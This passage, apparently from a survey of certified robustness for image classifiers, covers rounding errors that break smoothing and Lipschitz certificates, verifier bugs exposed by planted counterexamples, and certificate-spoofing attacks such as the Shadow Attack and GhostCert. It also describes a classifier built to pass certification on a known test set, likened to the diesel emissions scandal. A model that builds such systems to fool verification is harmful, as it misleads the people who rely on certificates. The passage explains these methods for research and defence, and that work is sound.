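Voráček and Hein used this effect to build a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier. Class 0 contains the first five of the ten original categories, and class 1 contains the rest. The base classifier stores 1,000 test images and works as follows:

1. If the noisy image passes the test for a stored image of class 1, return 1.
2. Otherwise, if it passes for a stored image of class 0, return 0.
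3. Otherwise, return 1 if the first colour value is above 127/255, and 0 if it isn't.

Standard smoothing with σ = 1 correctly classified all 1,000 test images and certified a radius of 3 for each. Yet each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The attacker changes the first colour value by 240/255 and all the others by 1/255, a perturbation of length 0.97. Noisy copies of the changed image no longer match any stored image, so the first colour value determines the answer.

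This classifier is useless for recognising anything outside its stored images and was designed only to produce false certificates. Voráček and Hein note that someone could combine it with a working network, using the classifier on a known or leaked test set and the network on all other inputs. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which car manufacturers' software detected emissions tests.

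It is less clear that rounding breaks smoothing for ordinary networks. Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothed MNIST classifiers and reported success rates of up to 21.11%. Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce these results. They object that the attack tried many perturbed inputs and seems to have counted a simple majority vote for the wrong class as a success. With enough attempts, some votes pick the wrong class by chance even if the smoothed classifier's true prediction never changes.

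The published rates fit that explanation. With the strongest noise, the success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 noisy copies to 4.79% with 10,000. More copies make a majority arising by chance less likely, but they don't reduce rounding errors.

### Drawing the rounded noise directly

Voráček and Hein's repair works for inputs with a fixed set of possible values, such as ordinary images:

1. Add a step to the base classifier that rounds every noisy colour value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 within a wide range. The smoothing theorem still applies.
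2. A noisy colour value can now take only a few thousand values. Calculate the probability of each value precisely enough that rounding cannot matter.
3. Draw the rounded values directly with those probabilities, using random 64-bit integers.

The program never adds a floating-point noise value to a pixel, so no rounding error from that addition can reveal the original image. A draw may still differ from the ideal one if it falls exactly on the boundary between two values. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the probability of even one such draw is below 0.000004. Like every smoothing certificate, this one also requires the random-number generator's outputs to be independent and correctly distributed.

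The repair changed certified accuracy very little for ordinary networks. Across three sets of CIFAR-10 networks, the two procedures never differed by more than one percentage point. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, one network had a certified accuracy of 50.2% under both. The sound procedure certifies a radius of 0.6 for the one-number classifier, so the certified ball excludes the change of prediction at 0.82. It also no longer certifies balls that contain the adversarial examples from the attack on the 1,000 stored images.

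The repair also adds little computing time if the program draws the noise once and reuses it for every test image. On CIFAR-10 this took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for standard smoothing. Drawing fresh noise for every image took 31.70 seconds per image. Reusing the noise doesn't weaken any individual certificate, but if the sample is unlucky, several certificates may fail together.

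These results are reassuring about the networks that Voráček and Hein tested, but they don't show that the standard procedure is sound, because a small difference in certified accuracy doesn't prove that every certificate is true.

### Planting counterexamples to test verifiers

Programs that search for deterministic proofs are complicated, so they can also fail because of ordinary bugs. These bugs are hard to notice because a ball that was wrongly certified can contain an adversarial example that attacks fail to find.

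Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this problem by training networks with counterexamples whose location they knew. Their inputs were random lists of 10 to 75 numbers with random labels, so the task has no meaning beyond testing verifiers. For each input they planned to protect badly, they chose a random point near a corner of the surrounding ℓ∞ ball. Training then had two goals:

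- The network should misclassify the chosen point, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the point easy to find.
- The network should classify everything else in the ball correctly. At each stage, an attack looked for other mistakes, and training corrected them. The program kept the perturbations from the latest 300 rounds, because fixing a new mistake often brought back an old one.

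Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start, and removed each planted counterexample if these attacks found an adversarial example in its ball. That left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. These points are hard to find because they lie very close to the decision boundary. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average ℓ∞ distance from a counterexample to a correctly classified point was 0.00026 and 0.00073, in balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

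They mixed these cases with others without a planted counterexample, so that a developer couldn't assume every ball was unsafe. Each verifier had 100 seconds per ball. Any claimed proof that one of the 206 balls with a planted counterexample is safe must be false.

| Verifier | False proofs | Balls it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting by neuron | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input | 7 | 206 |
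| NeuralSAT, splitting by neuron | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

All the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involved two networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both verifiers calculate bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library calculated bounds for the wrong layer without warning. Its developers have since corrected the error.

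Marabou's false proofs involved one network with the tanh activation function and two small vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how Marabou works with an external solver, but the cause is unknown. The 2024 version produced no false proofs, but it doesn't support transformers, which accounted for 19 of the 29 earlier errors.

No verifier returned a wrong answer on the 16 networks that used only standard convolutional or fully connected layers with ReLU. This doesn't establish that the verifiers are sound on such networks, because a verifier with a bug may time out before the bug affects its answer. On most of the 206 balls, the verifiers neither reported a proof nor found the counterexample.

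### Wrong verdicts in the verifier contest

The annual verifier contest, VNN-COMP, has a weaker way to catch false proofs. Its organizers usually don't know the right answers, so they rely on other verifiers to refute false proofs with valid counterexamples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The 2026 contest used the same scores.

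The one recorded wrong answer for α,β-CROWN in the regular track in 2026 is therefore only a lower limit on its number of wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues describe an example from 2023 in which false proofs went unrefuted. Marabou reported proofs of every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No participant could find a counterexample to any of the properties, so comparing the verifiers' results couldn't expose the error. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver.

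Comparing verifiers is also a weak check when they share code. On one of the average-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both claimed false proofs for all nine balls when they split by neuron, because both relied on the same faulty library. Agreement between two verifiers is better evidence if they calculate their bounds independently.

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance, so an input slightly outside the stated ball could count as a counterexample. If one verifier proved the ball safe and another presented a counterexample just outside it, the organizers could have had to accept both answers.

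Ladner and colleagues report a stricter rule for 2026. The input must satisfy the stated limits exactly, and the organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is valid and refutes any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but its answer can't be used against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle borderline cases, since another program could round the same network's calculations differently.

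### Certifying the network that actually runs

A proof that certifies a ball for a network as it runs on a computer must account for rounding errors at every point in the ball. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for the Lipschitz method, which bounds how fast the network's scores can change with the input.

Lipschitz certificates seem less vulnerable to rounding errors than exact ones because they usually understate the true radius. Voráček and Hein expected the errors in networks certified this way to be very small. Murray tested this with a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has a machine-checked proof. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but its proof assumes that the network makes none either.

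He found 30 counterexamples for each of three ordinary networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. All of them were in tiny balls around points almost on a decision boundary. In 32-bit arithmetic, the radii were between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii researchers normally use for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), an attack found no counterexample for any certified test image.

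Murray then changed the networks to make rounding matter. He added a constant of one million or more to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. Added constants don't affect a Lipschitz constant, so the certificates stayed essentially the same.

In floating-point arithmetic, the cancellation fails. For example, 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so if we add a million to the scores 0.12 and 0.10 and then subtract it, both become 0.125. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but some of its certificates at the normal radius were now false.

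| Altered network | Certified radius | Certificates with a known counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 (7.9%) |

The counterexamples are ordinary images with 8-bit pixel values. The true numbers of false certificates may be higher, since the attack doesn't find every counterexample.

No Lipschitz constant can account for these errors. However close two inputs are, rounding can separate their outputs by a fixed amount, so the network as it runs isn't a Lipschitz function at all. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the exact network and adds separate limits on rounding. Let m be the computed gap between the winning score and another class's score at x, and let L limit how fast that gap can change in exact arithmetic. The certifier approves a ball of radius ε if, for every other class,

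m > Lε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at x, and E₂ bounds it at any point in the ball. The exact gap at x may be smaller than the computed gap by up to E₁. Moving to another point in the ball reduces the exact gap by at most Lε, and the computed gap at that point may be smaller than the exact gap by up to E₂. If the computed gap at x is larger than E₁ + Lε + E₂, the network as run on the computer gives both points the same class. For example, with m = 0.50 and Lε = 0.45, the certificate holds if E₁ + E₂ < 0.05.

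The certifier calculates both limits layer by layer and checks that no number can grow too large for the format. A layer can magnify the error in its input by about as much as it can stretch a vector, and it adds new errors in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. In the altered networks those numbers are in the millions, so the limits become large. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate for which he had found a counterexample.

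Murray used Rocq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to prove that if the method's checks succeed, the floating-point network returns the same class for every input in the ball that the format can represent. The proof covers fully connected networks with activation functions that cause no rounding, such as ReLU, but not sigmoid or tanh. The certifier that Murray ran is a separate Python program without a formal proof, so it could still contain a bug of the kind that SoundnessBench exposed.

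The stricter condition can only remove certificates. Murray reports little loss of certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. Most of that loss disappears if the developer runs the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measures how far the results differ, since the theoretical error limits for 32-bit arithmetic are often much larger than the real errors. For 16-bit arithmetic, the limits are too large for the method to be useful. ERAN's GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for floating-point errors, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks in 32-bit arithmetic.

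### Which failures affect ordinary networks

For ordinary 32-bit networks, the counterexamples that researchers have traced to rounding lie either at the edge of the computed ball or in balls far too small to matter. A user who needs protection against perturbations of length 0.3 and has a computed radius of 0.31 has little reason to worry about rounding, although only a method that is sound for floating-point arithmetic can prove that the ball is safe.

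Lower precision makes these errors larger. When Murray ran the same ordinary networks in 16-bit arithmetic, he found counterexamples at radii of up to 0.009. Changing one colour value by two steps on the 0-to-255 scale moves an image a distance of 0.008, so the errors can be as large as real differences between images. The centres were again points near a decision boundary rather than test images.

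So far, counterexamples deep inside a ball of normal size have needed a contrived network, so they matter mainly when the person supplying the network benefits from the certificate. A secret test set would defeat Voráček and Hein's classifier, which has to store the test images in advance, but it wouldn't expose Murray's altered networks, whose false certificates don't depend on knowing those images. To catch those networks, a buyer would need a certifier that accounts for rounding.

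The average-pooling bug is different because an ordinary type of layer triggered it. Zhou and colleagues needed specially trained networks to show that the proofs were false, but the library would have calculated wrong bounds for any network with such a layer. The balls in old certificates for those networks may well contain no adversarial examples, but that remains unproven until a corrected verifier checks them again.

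## Can a valid certificate cover a wrong label?

Even a certificate computed without error guarantees only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball. That prediction can still be wrong, either because the true label changes somewhere inside the ball or because the classifier is already wrong at the centre.

### How close two classes can be

Suppose two inputs have different true labels and lie a distance d apart. If the classifier is right about both and has certified radii R₁ and R₂ around them, in the same norm as d, then

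R₁ + R₂ ≤ d

If the sum were larger than d, some point on the straight line between the inputs would lie inside both balls, so the classifier would have to give it both labels. At least one of the radii is therefore no larger than d/2, whichever classifier or method of proof we use.

This limit no longer applies if the classifier is wrong about the second input. The radius around the first can then exceed d, in which case its ball contains the misclassified second input. For example, our linear classifier has a certified radius of 2.4 at (3, 2). Suppose the true label is different at (1.8, 0.4), a distance of 2 away. The score there is 5.4 + 1.6 − 5 = 2, which is still positive, so both points get the same class. One of the two answers is therefore wrong, even though the certificate is valid.

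Changing b from −5 to −12 moves the boundary to halfway between the two points. The classifier then labels both correctly, with a certified radius of 1 around each. The smaller radius is better here, because any certified ball around (3, 2) with a radius above 2 must contain a misclassified point if the centre is classified correctly.

### Redrawing a digit

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such cases among MNIST digits. They call an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label has changed but the classifier's prediction hasn't. (Despite the name, it falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial example.)

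The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. If an image is purely black and white, no change smaller than 0.5 per pixel can affect the prediction. The classifier therefore has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 around that image, whatever network comes after this step. But an attacker can draw extra strokes on a black background in a grey just below the threshold, and this step will erase them. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person and become identical after this step.

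They also redrew digits without targeting any particular classifier. For each test digit, they found a similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and copied over only the pixels that seemed to matter. This changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels, with a mean of 25.9.

Forty people then labelled the results. Each person saw 100 images, half of them unaltered. For 48 of the 100 redrawn digits, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. For 34, at least 70% chose the original label, and for the other 18, people didn't reach 70% agreement on any label. The paper's table gives a success rate of 55%, perhaps because it counts the most common answer without requiring 70% agreement. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling doesn't explain the result.

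Changing about 3% of the pixels can make most people read a digit as a different one. Bafna and colleagues tested their sparse-recovery defence with up to 55 altered pixels. A defence that kept the original label under every change of that size would mislabel many redrawn digits. On the digits that people had relabelled, the sparse-recovery classifier matched the new labels only 38% of the time, compared with 54% for an ordinary network.

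### A certified network that disagrees with people

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to a certified network. Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2019 that this network still assigns the correct test label to 87% of MNIST test images under every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4.

The new study again used 40 people and the 70% rule. It added digits that one researcher had altered by hand in an image editor that enforced the ℓ∞ limit.

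| Altered digits | Share that people relabelled | Certified network's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3, automatic | 21% | not reported |
| Up to 0.3, by hand | 26% | not reported |
| Up to 0.4, automatic | 37% | 63% |
| Up to 0.4, by hand | 88% | 12% |

The network gave 96% of the automatically altered digits their original label, as we would expect from its certificates. People disagreed with many of those labels. On the 50 digits altered by hand, the network was about as accurate as guessing at random among the ten possible labels.

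This doesn't make any certificate false. The 87% figure comes from comparing the network's predictions with the original labels, on the assumption that a change of up to 0.4 per pixel can't turn one digit into another. Fifty images altered by one person don't give a precise failure rate for that assumption, but it failed for most of the digits that person tried.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains only clean, centred digits. If two certified test images have different labels, their balls of radius 0.4 can't overlap, so the images must differ by at least 0.8 in some pixel. The redrawn digits lie between the test images, so test accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier labels them.

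Tramèr and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show how a classifier can be accurate and still ignore the true label. Each input has two features. The first is 1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the world at large, but in the cleaned dataset the two features nearly always have the same sign.

A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on this dataset and withstands every ℓ∞ change below 1. But an attacker can change the true label without changing the prediction by moving the first feature from 0.5 to −0.01, a change of 0.51. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is a similar feature in MNIST. It helps identify the 8s in the dataset, but it does not reliably show whether an arbitrary drawing is an 8.

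### Are the usual radii small enough?

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations. On harder datasets, certified radii are usually much smaller than the changes researchers have used to alter labels.

| Dataset and norm | Certified radii | Changes that altered the label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 0.3 for about a quarter of the digits, 0.4 for most |
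| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 and 8/255 | 25/255 and 32/255 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | up to 3 | 19 to 23 |

For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers and another in which changes of 32/255 turned images of one class into another. The ImageNet distances come from individual edited photographs, such as one in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch. A radius of 3 is well below the distance at which the label changed for these examples.

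Each of these distances is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest input with a different true label, because a smaller edit might also change the label. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a small ℓ2 change is enough to hide a small object. If an object covers 3 by 3 pixels, changing each of its 27 colour values by 0.5 produces an ℓ2 change of 2.6, which is less than 3. They also cite an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 that makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

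The distance between test images of different classes is easier to measure, but it can overstate the safe radius. On MNIST, the certified images of different classes are at least 0.8 apart, which would suggest a safe radius of 0.4. But people assigned a new class to most of the hand-altered digits at 0.4 and to some at 0.3.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every input closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different label. We could then classify every input correctly with one labelled example per class, by choosing the label of the nearest example.

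*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification by arguing that robustness to small norm-bounded changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. It also argues that there may be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy, robustness and certifiability. The geometry allows this when differently labelled inputs are always more than 2R apart, because a classifier can then label them all correctly and have a certified radius of R around each.

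Tramèr and colleagues changed digits by 0.3 or 0.4 and had people relabel them. Even networks trained to withstand only perturbations below 0.1 agreed with people's labels less often than an undefended network did. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced this problem but didn't remove it. These errors are a side effect of the training. They lie outside balls of radius 0.1 around the original digits, so they don't put a wrong label inside a small certified ball.

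### When the centre is already wrong

If the classifier is wrong at the centre of a certified ball and the true label is the same throughout the ball, every answer in the ball is wrong. This can happen without an attacker. Randomized smoothing gives a positive radius with every answer it returns, so any wrong answer it returns is also certified. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 was right about 57% of unaltered images. For the other 43%, it returned a certified wrong answer or abstained.

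Certified accuracy excludes certified predictions with the wrong label, but a deployed system has no true labels to check against. It also centres the ball on the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered.

The rule about overlapping balls applies here too. Let x be the clean input and z the altered one, with certified radii Rₓ and R_z. If the classifier gives them different labels, the two balls can't overlap, so

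Rₓ + R_z ≤ ‖z − x‖

To get a large certified radius for a wrong answer, an attacker must therefore move the input well outside the clean input's certified ball. The wrong answer at z doesn't refute the certificate at x, because that certificate never covered z. (This assumes that both certificates are true, and randomized smoothing allows a small chance that one isn't.)

A change with a large ℓ2 norm can still be hard to see. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein demonstrated this in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) with their Shadow Attack, which looks for a subtle change that produces both a wrong label and a large certified radius. They call the resulting certificates "spoofed", although the certificates are true. On smoothed classifiers, the attack found a wrong label for every validation image on which the classifier didn't abstain. A version limited to greyscale changes succeeded on 98.5%.

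| Test set | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the spoofed radii are larger on average, but on ImageNet they are only slightly larger, and only for the weakest noise. They tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image to save time, so a longer search might have found larger radii.

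The CIFAR-10 results show that a minimum radius is an unreliable filter for attacks. With σ = 0.12, almost all the spoofed radii were close to 0.22. A system that rejected every image with a radius below 0.2 would reject most natural images and accept nearly all the attacked ones.

Deterministic certificates have the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks that their developers had trained to be easy to certify with bound propagation. For the larger networks and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an average of 33% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate. Only 29% of natural images received the right label with a certificate. (For 2/255, the text says that about 15% of the attacks produced a certificate, while the table implies 46% to 50%.)

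### Smaller changes on ImageNet

In 2026, Vo, Haq and colleagues, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, presented GhostCert, which can spoof certificates on ImageNet with much smaller changes. We can compare both attacks on two of their example photographs:

| Photograph and attack | Clean radius | Spoofed radius | Sum of the radii | ℓ2 size of the change |
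|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Shadow Attack | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 13.28 |
| First, GhostCert | 0.40 | 1.23 | 1.63 | 4 |
| Second, Shadow Attack | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 12.94 |
| Second, GhostCert | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 6 |

In every row, the change is longer than the sum of the radii, as the inequality requires. GhostCert's change to the first photograph is ten times as long as the clean image's certified radius. But a change of that length, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, would alter each colour value by less than three steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

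Vo and colleagues tested 100 correctly classified images for each combination of classifier and noise level. With σ = 0.25, GhostCert made a smoothed ensemble of three networks misclassify nearly all of them, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for a specific wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%.

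Adding a diffusion denoiser to smoothing, as DensePure does, helped but didn't prevent the attack. GhostCert's success rate against DensePure ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on how large a change the attacker could make.

These rates include any wrong label, whatever its certified radius, except where the attacker needed a particular label. They don't measure how often the spoofed radius was larger than the original. With σ = 1, the ensemble's average spoofed radius was smaller than its average original radius.

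The evidence that people would overlook the changes is also limited. In a study by Vo and colleagues, people compared images from the two attacks and judged GhostCert's more natural in 58% to 74% of cases. This doesn't measure how often someone would notice that a GhostCert image had been altered.

### Whole regions of wrong answers

In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues used verification to prove that a network is wrong throughout a region. They collected adversarial examples near a test image, fitted a box around them, and shrank the box until a verifier could prove that every input in it gets the same wrong label. This worked for 193 of 194 combinations of image and wrong label across five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

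On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the median box contained about 10⁵⁷³ images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a box of that size allows an average of only about 1.5 levels for each value. Dimitrov and colleagues searched for these boxes within an ℓ∞ distance of about 2/255 from each test image. A ball of that radius can contain up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, images, so the box covers a tiny fraction of it.

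They also proved that some ranges of rotation, scaling and similar changes always lead to a wrong label. Random sampling would have been less reliable than a proof. They used sampling to find 24 regions in which an average of 95.5% of the sampled images got the wrong label, then checked the corner of each region nearest the original image. In 14 of these corners, fewer than half of the images got the wrong label, and in 9 of those 14, none did.

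A verifier could correctly certify a small ball inside one of the proven boxes for the wrong label. It could also correctly certify a ball around the nearby, correctly classified test image for the right label, but that ball can't overlap the box, since no input can get both labels.

Dimitrov and colleagues also used the centres of such boxes to attack smoothed versions of their networks. On average, the wrong labels had certified radii two to six times as large as those from the individual attacks used to build the boxes. The method depends on verifiers that did not scale to ImageNet networks at the time.

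### What attackers learn from a certificate

An attacker can also use a certificate to rule out regions that contain no adversarial examples. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this in *Et Tu Certifications* to find smaller perturbations. While the prediction is still right, the attacker can skip everything inside the current certified ball. Once the search finds a point with a wrong label, the attacker can move back towards the clean image by almost that point's certified radius without losing the wrong label. For example, if the point is 1.5 from the clean image and has a certified radius of 0.3, the attacker can move to a distance just above 1.2.

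The table compares their attack on smoothed classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that doesn't use certificates. In both cases σ is 0.5. The last column shows how far the attack exceeded the clean image's certified radius.

| Test set | Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 size | Excess over the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | with certificates | 90% | 2.02 | 82% |
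| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | with certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| ImageNet | with certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the success rates are similar, using certificates made the median perturbation 7% and 10% smaller. With σ = 1, the reductions were about 15% and 14%. The larger reduction on ImageNet is harder to interpret because the medians include only successful attacks, and the images on which the certificate-based attack failed may be the ones that need larger perturbations.

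These attacks don't break any certificates, because the adversarial examples they find lie outside the certified ball. Publishing a certificate doesn't help an attacker whose perturbation budget is smaller than the certified radius. If the budget is larger, the certificate can make the search more efficient, and the attacker may find an adversarial example that another attack would miss.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. With smoothing, the defender must also withhold the vote shares, because anyone who knows them and σ can calculate the radius. But Cullen and colleagues' attack assumes access to the network's gradients, and an attacker with a full copy of the network can calculate certificates anyway. Secrecy helps more against attackers without a copy, although they could train a substitute network.

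### What a large radius tells a user

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue that certification doesn't yet amount to security, because users can't tell from a certificate whether someone has altered the input. They expect adversarial examples to generally have smaller radii, because these inputs tend to lie near decision boundaries, but they stress that no theory guarantees this.

The Shadow Attack's results on CIFAR-10 show that an attacker can reverse this pattern. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is currently the only reliable information a user can act on.

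That conclusion is too pessimistic if the user knows the attacker's budget. Suppose a system labels a photograph "red fox" with a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.2:

- If the sender can't have changed the photograph by 1.2 or more, the original would also have been labelled "red fox". An attack within that budget didn't cause the label.
- If the sender could have made a larger change, the label may be the result of an attack. The spoofed certificates in GhostCert's two examples have a radius of 1.23.
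- The photograph may not show a red fox in either case, because the classifier may have been wrong about the original.

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change it by much more than 1.2 in ℓ2, so the budget must cover such changes too.

To estimate how likely the label is to be right, the user needs accuracy figures for similar images. If the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, the original photograph must be at least 0.7 from the nearest change of prediction, because a ball of that radius around it fits inside the certified ball. The user could therefore check how often the classifier is right about unaltered, labelled images with a radius of at least 0.7. That figure can still mislead if an attacker chooses which photographs to submit, since the attacker can look for one that the classifier already gets wrong with a large radius and submit it unaltered.
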